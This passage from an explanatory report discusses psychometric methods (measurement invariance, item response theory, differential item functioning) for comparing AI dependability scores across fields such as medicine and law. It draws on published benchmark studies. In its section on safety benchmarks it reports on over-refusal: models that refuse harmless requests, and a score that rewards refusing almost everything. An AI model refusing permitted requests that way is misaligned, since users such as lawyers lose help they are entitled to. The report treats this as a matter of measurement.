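| 2 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 95 | 85 | 100 |

An update that raises η by one unit now adds 5 points in medicine and 10 in law, so a developer that made equal progress in both fields would seem to have improved twice as much in law. If the loadings were equal, adding 10 points to every legal score would make the two scales match. No fixed correction works with unequal loadings, because the gap between the scores changes with the quality of the system. The legal score is 10 points below the medical score at η = 0, equal to it at η = 2, and 5 points above it at η = 3.

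The traditional test for metric invariance uses the chi-square statistic, which rises as a model's fit worsens. If forcing the loadings to be equal raises chi-square by more than chance would explain, the analyst rejects metric invariance. But chi-square is proportional to sample size, so in a large sample even a trivial difference leads to rejection.

*Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates*, a 2026 paper on a different statistical problem, includes a check on questionnaire answers from 9,491 boys and girls. Forcing the intercepts to be equal raised chi-square by 146, far above the significance threshold of about 9.5. In a sample of 500, the same discrepancy would have raised it by only about 8, which is not statistically significant.

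Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI) instead. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. A common rule, based on Cheung and Rensvold's 2002 simulations, is that invariance fails if CFI drops by more than 0.01 from one model to the next. In the sample of boys and girls, CFI dropped by 0.004 when the intercepts were made equal, so the intercepts passed by this rule.

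The limit of 0.01 is a convention, and other researchers use different limits. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows a drop of 0.02 for loadings and 0.01 for intercepts. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were not invariant and found that a stricter limit of 0.002 worked well.

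The choice of limit can determine the result. *A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare* compares two professional groups of Italian healthcare workers who answered the same questions about their jobs. CFI was 0.921 for the configural model, 0.918 with equal loadings and 0.909 with equal intercepts. The drops of 0.003 and 0.009 are within the usual limit but exceed the stricter one.

#### Scalar invariance

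Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If law had the same intercept and loading as medicine, the legal system with η = 1 would have an expected score of 85 and would correctly rank above the medical system, which has 80. All the comparisons across fields in the first section require at least scalar invariance.

The test for scalar invariance compares the differences between fields across sub-scores. Suppose systems used in law are, on average, two units less dependable than those used in medicine. A sub-score with a loading of 5 should then be 10 points lower in law, and one with a loading of 3 should be 6 points lower. If a third sub-score, also with a loading of 3, is 20 points lower, dependability explains only 6 of those points, so that sub-score must have a different intercept in law than in medicine.

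This test can detect a shift in some items' intercepts relative to the others, but not a shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading. Suppose the legal systems are just as dependable as the medical ones, but the legal intercepts are lower by 10, 6 and 6 points. The data will look the same as if the intercepts were equal and the legal systems were two units less dependable.

Scalar invariance often fails where metric invariance holds. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares Black and White respondents in four sets of US survey data. The loadings matched in all four, but three failed the test for equal intercepts or thresholds (thresholds play a similar role to intercepts for questions with a few fixed answers). In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), a language model simulated men's and women's answers to a questionnaire. Making the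 loadings equal barely changed the model fit, with CFI going from 0.954 to 0.953, but making the intercepts equal lowered CFI to 0.932.

Researchers have often skipped the intercept test. Wu and colleagues cite a review from 2000 in which 99% of invariance studies in applied psychology tested the loadings, but only 12% tested the intercepts. Full scalar invariance is also rare in survey data, so statisticians have developed partial and approximate versions. Some researchers dispute that comparisons need invariance at all.

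#### Strict invariance

Strict invariance also requires the variance of ε to be equal in both groups, so that scores are equally noisy. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies don't test for it, because it doesn't directly affect comparisons of group averages. Meredith argued that it is essential when people use scores to select individuals, because otherwise equally qualified candidates have different chances of being chosen. Wu and colleagues agree and treat it as necessary for invariance.

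A shared pass mark shows why it matters how the score is used. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and medicine and law both have ν = 80 and λ = 5, but the normally distributed noise has a standard deviation of 5 points in medicine and 10 in law. A legal test with a quarter as many items could easily be that much noisier.

- A system with η = −2 has an expected score of 70 and should fail. It passes 16% of the time in medicine and 31% of the time in law.
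- A system with η = 0 has an expected score of 80 and should pass. It passes 84% of the time in medicine and 69% of the time in law.

The average scores of many such systems would be fully comparable. But a regulator who applied the pass mark to single results would approve about twice as many unfit systems in law as in medicine, and reject about twice as many good ones.

### The same conditions for right and wrong answers

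The factor model has no upper limit. With ν = 70 and λ = 10, a system with η = 4 would have an expected score of 110 out of 100. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this by modelling the probability that a system answers each item correctly. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, is the formula for judges' severity from the previous section without the term for the judge:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − δ

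Factor analysts write the trait θ as η. A system whose trait level equals an item's difficulty, δ, has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

The Rasch model treats every item as equally good at separating strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a:

log-odds of a correct answer = a(θ − δ)

For an item with δ = 0 and a = 2, a system at θ = 1 answers correctly 88% of the time and one at θ = −1 does so 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the system is good.

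Multiplying out the formula gives aθ − aδ, which has the same form as λη + ν. Discrimination (a) corresponds to the loading (λ), and difficulty (δ) helps to set the intercept (ν). Metric invariance corresponds to equal discriminations, and scalar invariance to equal discriminations and difficulties. Items scored only as right or wrong need no separate condition for noise, because the probability of a correct answer determines the whole distribution of responses.

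In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) applied both methods to mood ratings from Minnesota and China to find out whether the ratings were comparable.

### Finding items that behave differently

Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another at the same level of the trait. For example, a pharmacology question that uses a drug's American brand name may be harder for British doctors than for equally knowledgeable American ones. A lower success rate alone doesn't prove DIF, because one group may know less. A method for detecting DIF has to separate these two explanations.

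Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this for language models in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and looked for problems whose difficulty changed in translation. They also gave 103 models a test of general and professional knowledge in seven languages.

They could not simply compare an item's difficulty in English with its difficulty in Swahili. Fitting the Rasch model separately to each language gives each scale its own arbitrary zero. Comparing the raw numbers would have meant assuming that the models were, on average, equally able in both languages. Dhar and colleagues used anchor items instead:

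1. They fitted a Rasch model to the results in each language, which gave every item a difficulty in that language.
2. They ranked the items by difficulty within each language, and calculated how much each item's rank varied across languages. The quarter with the most stable ranks became the anchors.
3. They used the anchors to put the English difficulties and those of each other language on one scale.
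4. For each remaining item, they calculated how much its difficulty still differed from English after this adjustment.
5. They tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain, with a correction that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the items flagged.

Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English. An item whose difficulty rises from −0.5 in English to 0.4 in Swahili is 0.9 units harder. Subtracting the anchors' 0.8 leaves 0.1, which is probably noise. An item that rises from 0 to 2.0 is still 1.2 units harder after the same adjustment. If the standard error is 0.3, that difference is four standard errors, so the item shows DIF, perhaps because its translation is ambiguous.

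Dhar and colleagues found that the instability came from particular items, not from whole languages. That conclusion depends on the anchors, because if translation made every item harder by the same amount, the adjustment would remove the change and the models would seem less able in that language.

The method can also miss changes in discrimination, because the Rasch model has no term for it. Such changes may be common. Dhar and colleagues measured how similar the rankings of the mathematics items were across languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance would produce values near 0. With the two-parameter model, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

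### Groups of people and fields of work

The classical theory assumes that everyone answers the same items. Meredith starts from a population of individuals who can all suitably take one test, and then picks out groups by characteristics such as sex, age or ethnicity. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, likewise describe comparisons between groups of people or countries, at one or more points in time. In medicine and law the items change, and often the test takers stay the same:

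| | Same items | Different items |
|---|---|---|
| Different test takers | Men and women who answer one questionnaire | A medical system and a legal system, each tested in its own field |
| Same test takers | Pupils who repeat a test a year later, or models that answer translated questions | One set of models that answers medical and legal questions |

Measurement invariance is harder to test across fields than across languages. A mathematics problem in Swahili has an obvious counterpart in English, so Dhar and colleagues could check whether its difficulty had changed. A legal question about cross-examination has no counterpart in a medical test. Without such pairs, an analyst cannot check whether an item has the same loading or intercept in both fields, and has no ready-made anchor items.

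The definition still makes sense if x is a system's score on a whole test and g is the field the test covers. Equally dependable systems should then have the same distribution of scores on the medical and legal tests. But to check this, an analyst needs another way to align the two scales.

A general-purpose AI model can take both the medical and the legal test, whereas a survey respondent in Minnesota can't answer again as a resident of China. Analysts can therefore check whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other, and can try to use the models to connect the two scales, a process called linking. Linking works only if analysts can justify an assumption about how each model's dependability in medicine relates to its dependability in law.

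Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built from very few originals. A hundred models may therefore provide much less independent evidence than a hundred people. Developers can also train a model for one field. On MMLU, a widely used test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, extra legal training could raise a model's overall average even if the model got worse at chemistry. Sühr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot assume invariance even between models that answer the same questions.

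Specialised products are even harder to compare. If each has taken only its own field's test, the two results share no items or test takers, so they contain no information about how the scales correspond.

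## Is dependability one trait or several?

Every test of invariance assumes there is a trait to measure. Even configural invariance, the weakest level, requires the same items to reflect the same trait in both fields. It isn't obvious that dependability is a single trait, because the engineering definition combines several separate attributes.

### Trait or composite

A score can estimate a trait or be a composite. If it estimates a trait, the trait causes the answers. A system with a higher level of the trait (η) does better on every item with a positive loading, so results on different items should rise and fall together. Leaving out a few items makes the estimate noisier, but it still measures the same trait.

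A composite is a weighted sum of parts that somebody has chosen:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a result, such as accuracy or a refusal rate, and each w is its weight. A consumer price index similarly combines the prices of bread, rent and bus fares, which don't have to rise together, and nobody claims that one hidden trait causes them all. If statisticians left out rent, the index would measure something else. Credo AI's industry scores are also composites, because the company chooses the benchmarks and their weights.

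Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that the two kinds of score imply opposite directions of causation, since a trait produces the results, while a composite is calculated from them. The arithmetic can be identical, so the number alone doesn't show which kind it is. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

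Suppose a dependability score is the plain average of two scores, one for accuracy and one for refusing improper requests. System A gets 90 for accuracy and 50 for refusals, system B gets the reverse, and both average 70. If one trait caused both results, such splits would be rare, because a system that did well on one part would usually do well on the other. If the score combines separate traits, such splits are unsurprising, and two systems with the same score may need quite different supervision.

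Invariance tests suit traits because the tests compare loadings estimated from the data. A composite instead uses weights that somebody chose. Its parts can be unrelated or even negatively correlated without making it a bad index, so failing an invariance test would not show that a composite is useless.

Two composite scores are comparable if they have the same parts, the same weights and the same scoring rule for each part. A system with an accuracy score of 90 and a refusal score of 60 gets 75 with equal weights, but 82.5 if accuracy counts three times as much as refusal. A medical publisher and a legal publisher using these two weightings would give different scores for identical results.

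Treating dependability as a composite removes the need to show that its parts reflect one trait, but each part still has to be comparable across fields. Even if both fields use the same formula, the medical accuracy figure comes from medical items and the legal one from legal items, so harder legal items would lower the legal composite.

### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether the parts of a safety score behave like one trait, using eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover needless refusals, health requests that may be harmful in context, and truthfulness.

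The analysis had four steps:

1. The team collected one response per model to each of 5,255 items, and scored it with the judge that each benchmark prescribes.
2. They dropped the items on which every model had the same result, which left 5,067.
3. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately. This gave each model eight trait estimates, one per benchmark.
4. They ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates, using the 134 models with no missing scores.

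One factor explained 47% of the variance between models in those eight estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These percentages do not describe variation in the models' individual answers. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.88 with two factors, below the conventional minimum of 0.95, and 0.97 with three.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks that loaded on them:

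- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01.
- **Contextual harm.** This factor combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, the health benchmark. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

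There is strong evidence against a single factor, but weaker evidence for exactly three. RMSEA measures misfit, and values below 0.06 count as close fit. The one-factor model scored 0.32, and no solution scored as low as 0.06. A comparison with random data supported three factors by one method and two by another. When the team fitted statistical models directly to the individual answers, a second trait improved predictions for held-out models about twice as much as a third did. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

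The third factor may also come partly from how the benchmarks are scored. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response. A model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both for that reason alone. The label "truthfulness" is imprecise as well, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusals.

The results also show that a composite can hide a trade-off. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The average correlation among the three benchmarks was −0.18. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that needless refusals counted in a model's favour, the average correlation rose to 0.78. The rank correlation between a test of 25 well-chosen items and the three-benchmark average then rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

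The reversed score is a much better measure of a single trait, but few buyers would want to maximise it, because a model could get a high score by refusing almost everything. The original average makes little sense as a measure of one trait, but it is closer to what most buyers want, which is a system that refuses harmful requests and answers the rest. How much each half should count depends on the use. A criminal defence lawyer has to ask about drug dealing and fraud, so needless refusals may be a bigger problem for that lawyer than for a hospital. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that any combined score involves a substantive choice about how to value these outcomes.

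### When a safety test measures reasoning

A benchmark can also reflect a different trait from the one in its description. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a method for finding this out, from a non-profit AI research institute. It uses multidimensional IRT, in which an item can depend on more than one trait. With two traits, the model is

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the system's levels of the two traits, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations, and d is how easy the item is. If a₁ is 1.5 and a₂ is 0.1, one more unit of the first trait raises the log-odds by 1.5, while one more unit of the second barely changes them.

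Ai2 fitted the method to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. Developers normally use six of the benchmarks to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The method had no information about which were which, but it found two main traits that matched this division. Ai2 then correlated the models' levels of each trait with their benchmark scores. The direction of an estimated trait is arbitrary, and on Ai2's safety scale the models that do better on tests of refusing harmful requests have lower values. A correlation near −1 with safety therefore means that a benchmark tracks safety closely. These are five of the results:

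| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and problem solving | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Absence of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

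BBQ, usually classed as a safety benchmark, has almost no relation to the safety trait here. One of its questions concerns a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer correctly, a model must avoid assumptions about age and keep track of who did what. A weak model can lose track of this even if its answers don't generally follow stereotypes, so a low BBQ score may reflect weak reasoning more than bias.

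WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system, and it counts a wrong answer or a refusal as good. Models that reason well tend to know more, so they score worse.

Ai2 found one safety trait, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two. The results are compatible, because factor analysis can detect only the differences its tests bring out. Ai2's safety benchmarks mostly covered harmful requests and did not include TruthfulQA, so a separate truthfulness trait was unlikely to appear. Ai2 says that another mix of benchmarks could produce other traits, and that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier.

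Medical and legal safety scores could also measure different traits. Suppose the medical score came mainly from long case histories and the legal one mainly from requests to break professional rules. The medical score might then reflect reasoning, as BBQ does, and the legal score refusal strictness, as HarmBench does. Configural invariance would fail even if both publishers called their number "safety".

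### A general factor and what it leaves out

Models' scores on capability benchmarks are much more strongly correlated with one another than their scores on safety benchmarks are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten capability benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, compared with 47% for the eight safety benchmarks.

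Earlier studies found similar but less consistent results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributes 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests to a general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead reports three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), none of which is a subject such as medicine. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers a small set of models, all the benchmarks correlate positively, but the correlation between a coding test and MMLU-Pro is only 0.04.

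Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Its six benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. The team drew a random sample of items from each benchmark 400 times and fitted every structure to each sample. They also checked how well each structure predicted answers that had not been used to fit it, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

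| Structure | Assumption | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every item | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | Six related abilities | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.80 | 0.91 |
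| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities can be related | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The correlated bifactor model fits the data best but predicts new answers badly, a sign that it has adapted to accidents of the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model. In this model, two independent abilities affect each answer:

y = λ₁g + λ₂s + ε

The general ability g affects every item, and the specific ability s affects only the items in one benchmark. For a mathematics item with λ₁ = 0.6 and λ₂ = 0.3, a model with g = 1 and average mathematics-specific ability (s = 0) has an expected result 0.6 above the average. If its mathematics-specific ability is −1, that advantage shrinks to 0.3.

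Dependability could consist of one general trait and a specific one for each field. A score in medicine or law would then combine the general trait with the one specific to that field. The general part might be comparable across fields even if the full scores were not.

The bifactor model's CFI of 0.80 is still well short of the usual cut-off of 0.95, and a model that fits this poorly would normally fail the test for configural invariance. Hardy and colleagues argue that fixed cut-offs for fit don't suit data on this scale, and they give more weight to prediction. They also concede that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so in data from language models.

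The poor fit comes partly from links between items that none of the six structures explains. If the factors accounted for everything that items have in common, a model's result on one item would give no further information about its result on another once its factor scores were known. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of items that violated this condition, called local independence, under every structure.

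Such links can come from something other than the subject of the questions. For example, if a marking program rejects answers in the wrong format, models that often make formatting mistakes will often fail both a question on contract law and one on drug doses. Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the items at random between benchmarks and found that the more flexible structures could still fit well. The benchmark an item belongs to therefore explains only part of what it shares with other items. Medical and legal scores could correlate because the tests share a format or judge, or diverge because their formats differ.

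In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in the models' benchmark scores among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Type of training or deployment | 2% |
| Combinations of these | 27% |
| Unexplained | 15% |

The benchmark's share mostly reflects difficulty. The average score was 49% on one reasoning benchmark and 12% on the mathematics items. Someone who compared one model's reasoning score with another's mathematics score would learn much more about the benchmarks than about the models. Comparing a medical score with a legal one has the same weakness, though the benchmark's share could be larger or smaller there.

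The contributor's share reflects differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record. Adjusting for influences like these changed the top of the ranking most. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%.

### Do medicine and law emerge as separate factors?

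The most direct evidence comes from MMLU, which has separate sections for medical and legal subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed answers from 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects. They estimated a separate trait for each subject, and a general trait that was as close as possible, on average, to all 56. They then compared how each trait ranked the models:

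| Subject | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| College medicine | 0.997 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 |
| International law | 0.988 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Medicine and law barely differ from the general trait, while some mathematical subjects clearly do. The published figures also limit how much medicine and law can differ from each other. Each trait is a list of numbers, one per model, and can be treated as a direction in space. The correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between their directions. The sines that Xie and colleagues report place professional law 4.6 degrees from the general trait and professional medicine 7.8 degrees from it. The two subjects can therefore be at most 12.4 degrees apart, so their correlation is at least 0.977.

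This may overstate the similarity. The method deliberately pulls each subject towards the general trait to make better use of limited data. The plain correlations between subject scores range from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916, although random error in the scores makes those figures too low. About 98% of the models are community variants, mostly built from a few originals. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

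The law questions also contained some information that a single trait couldn't capture. When Xie and colleagues used one trait for all 56 subjects, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places in the ranking. These models had done unusually well on certain items, especially in professional law, moral scenarios and elementary mathematics. They may have had real strengths in those subjects, or their training data may have included the test questions. Users of the leaderboard had already questioned the results of some top-ranked models.

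In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) divided MMLU into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and everything else. Across 1,000 language models, ability in the two parts had a correlation of 0.965, but a statistical model with two traits predicted held-out answers better than one with a single trait. This split is of little use for comparing medicine with law, because MMLU's designers put both professional medicine and professional law outside STEM.

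The study shows that a high correlation can hide large exceptions. The gap between the two abilities was no more than 0.25 standard deviations for 83.5% of models, but for Qwen2-72B it was 0.88 in favour of STEM. A buyer who relied on that model's overall score would underestimate its mathematics and overestimate its performance elsewhere.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, also has subject labels. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson used 29 models and 428 questions to test whether eight such labels corresponded to separate abilities. The labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. Ability in biology and medicine correlated at 0.866 with overall ability.

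Sharma and colleagues also report that one general factor accounts for 99.8% of the variance the items share. This is weak evidence, because they calculated the figure from a statistical model that already assumed a single factor. A confirmatory factor analysis would have been a proper test, but they could not run one with only 29 models. The exam also has no separate category for law, so it can't show whether law differs from medicine.

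A high correlation across thousands of models also may not hold among the few that a hospital or law firm might consider. In an invented example, a model's medical and legal abilities are each the sum of a general ability and an independent field-specific one with a variance of 0.03. If general ability has a variance of 1, the correlation between the fields is 1 ÷ 1.03, or 0.97. Among the best models, general ability might have a variance of only 0.05, which would lower the correlation to 0.05 ÷ 0.08, or about 0.63, even though the field-specific abilities vary as much as before. Xie and colleagues' models range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, so much of the agreement between fields may come from large differences in general ability.

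Nor does a high correlation make scores comparable, because it gives no information about whether the intercepts match.

### Behaviour or subject?

The studies of subject categories all count correct answers to exam questions. The studies that cover safety have almost nothing on medicine and law. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included one health benchmark, with 200 items, and no legal one. In the data from Ai2 and from Hardy and colleagues, legal and medical questions appear mainly within MMLU-Pro, which both studies treat as a single benchmark. None of these studies measured hallucinations, refusals and consistency separately in both fields. TRIDENT tests refusals in both, but only ten models were tested on both parts, which is too few for a factor analysis.

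A suitable study would give one large and varied set of models several kinds of test in each field. With accuracy and refusal tests in medicine and law, for example, the correlations could follow either of these invented patterns:

| Pair of scores | If dependability divides by behaviour | If it divides by field |
|---|---|---|
| Medical refusal and legal refusal | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Medical accuracy and legal accuracy | 0.8 | 0.1 |
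| Medical accuracy and medical refusal | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Legal accuracy and legal refusal | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If dependability divides by behaviour, into refusal and accuracy, the same two traits appear in each field, and configural invariance can hold for each trait. Analysts could then test whether medical and legal refusal scores are comparable, and do the same for accuracy. A single score for each field would still combine the two traits. If dependability divides by field instead, one score could summarise a system's dependability in medicine and another its dependability in law, but the two scores would measure different traits.

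The existing evidence suggests that dependability divides by behaviour rather than by field. Models that do well on refusal don't necessarily do well on truthfulness, while scores in medical and legal subjects are nearly the same. But this evidence comes mostly from general-purpose models, and training for one field could change the pattern, as the poor results of some legal models in TRIDENT suggest. A developer could improve a model's legal knowledge without improving its refusals, or could make the refusals worse.

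## Do test questions work the same way for every model?

Even if refusing improper requests is the same trait in medicine and in law, an analyst can compare scores for it only by using questions that are equally hard for all equally dependable systems. Without them, the two scales have no common reference point. Researchers have tested how consistently questions work when the language, the model family or the software around a model changes. They did not compare medicine with law, but the same problems would arise there.

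### When only the language changes

Translation is the closest tested case to a change of field. Dhar and colleagues compared mathematics problems and MMLU questions across languages, using the questions with the steadiest difficulty as anchors. After this adjustment, an average of 48% of the other mathematics problems and 32% of the other MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English.

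Much of the MMLU figure comes from Swahili, in which 69% of questions showed DIF, compared with 21% to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. For a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, DIF typically changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

As in the mathematics test, the order of MMLU questions by difficulty was more consistent across languages than their order by discrimination. Kendall's W, the measure of consistency used here, is 1 for identical orders and averages 1 divided by the number of languages for unrelated ones.

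| Test | Agreement on difficulty | Agreement on discrimination | Unrelated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 11 languages | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, seven languages | 0.51 to 0.66 | 0.13 to 0.32 | 0.14 |

The difficulty figures come from the one-parameter (Rasch) model and the discrimination figures from the two-parameter model. The MMLU ranges cover six groups of subjects. Agreement is moderate on difficulty but weak on discrimination, where the lowest figure is no better than chance.

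Random error explains only part of that weakness. Dhar and colleagues split the 102 models in the mathematics test into random halves and estimated discrimination separately in each half. Within the same language, the two sets of estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.61. The average between languages was 0.10.

Unstable discrimination matters because the two-parameter model uses discrimination to weight the answers. Suppose a test has five items with discrimination a = 2 and five with a = 0.5. Model A answers only the first five correctly, and model B only the other five. Both score 50%, but A's correct answers have a total weight of 10 and B's only 2.5, so A gets a much higher trait estimate. Jo and Wilson warn in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) that people can easily misread such differences. If the items that discriminate well in one language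 or field discriminate poorly in another, A's advantage disappears.

Simpler statistical models therefore transfer better to new settings. Dhar and colleagues shortened MMLU by half, choosing the most informative questions in one language and using them to rank new AI models in another. The median correlation between the short test's ranking and the full test's was 0.88 with the one-parameter statistical model and 0.78 with the two-parameter one.

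There is some evidence that scientific and medical questions are steadier than others. Agreement on difficulty averaged 0.65 for STEM and medicine combined, compared with 0.56 for business, the humanities, the social sciences and all other subjects. Dhar and colleagues suggest that translation changes facts and reasoning steps less than it changes questions that depend on culture.

However, Dhar and colleagues found DIF in 45% of STEM questions, compared with 26% of medical questions and 24% of humanities questions. One possible reason is that STEM questions vary more in difficulty, so a question can become much harder or easier without changing its rank much. MMLU's designers class law with the humanities, and Dhar and colleagues give no separate figure for law. No group had more than 102 questions, so the gap between medicine and the humanities is about two questions, too few to show whether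 medical questions are more or less stable than legal ones.

A legal question can't be checked against a medical original the way a translated question can be checked against its source. But some of the DIF in translation comes from the languages themselves. A poor Swahili translation, or a model that knows little Swahili, would not affect a comparison of two tests in English. The rates of 32% and 48% are therefore not forecasts for medicine and law.

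A short set of anchor questions would probably be risky. Suppose an analyst writes 20 pairs of questions, each pair testing the same skill once on a clinic letter and once on a contract. The difference in difficulty between the two questions varies randomly from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. The average of the 20 differences has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √20, or 0.34. A medical system that scores 80% and a legal system that scores 70% are only 0.54 apart on the same scale, so an unlucky choice of anchors could create or cancel the whole gap.

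### When the model family changes

Equally able models can also differ in which questions they get right. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five families of models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They used answers from thousands of models on five benchmarks and tested whether rankings would survive without the questions that separated the families most:

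1. They divided the models into two halves so that no owner, meaning the person or organisation that published a model, had models in both.
2. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities without using the family labels. They allowed for many separate abilities, up to 128 on some benchmarks.
3. For each question, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than those abilities predicted.
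4. They kept the half of the questions on which the families differed least, and weighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and rough difficulty levels.
5. They ranked models from the other half on this shorter test, and then swapped the halves.
6. They compared the results with those of 1,000 random tests of the same length and mix.

The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.90 and 0.95. Near ties were much less stable. These are the results for pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point:

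| Benchmark | Pairs reversed on the low-DIF test | Pairs reversed on a typical random test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

A reversal rate of 50% would mean the order on the full test was no guide to the order on the shorter one. MMLU-Pro's rate was close to that, although it had only 308 such pairs. On WinoGrande, near ties reversed about a third of the time whichever questions were dropped.

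Differences between model families do not explain all of this. In the four benchmarks with extra reversals, pairs of models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random tests. No family gained on every benchmark. When two language models labelled the content of 250 pairs of questions, no topic or style reliably distinguished the high-DIF questions.

Some of what the method flags as DIF may also be real skill. If developers trained one model family heavily on a narrow topic, its models would do better on that topic than their other abilities predicted. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their adjustment for ability may be incomplete, and they don't claim that the shorter test is a better measure.

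Published gaps between leading models are often small enough for this to matter. In the hallucination tests by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less than two points apart both on average and on legal cases. Those tests are of a different kind, so Zheng and Yang's reversal rates may not apply to them. Still, a law firm would be unwise to choose a model because of such a small lead without checking that the lead holds on different questions.

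Family DIF could also distort a link between fields. Suppose most of the models that take both a medical and a legal test are Qwen models, and the legal test contains many questions that favour Qwen. The legal test will then seem easier than it is for other families, and the link will understate those families' dependability in law.

### Answer habits

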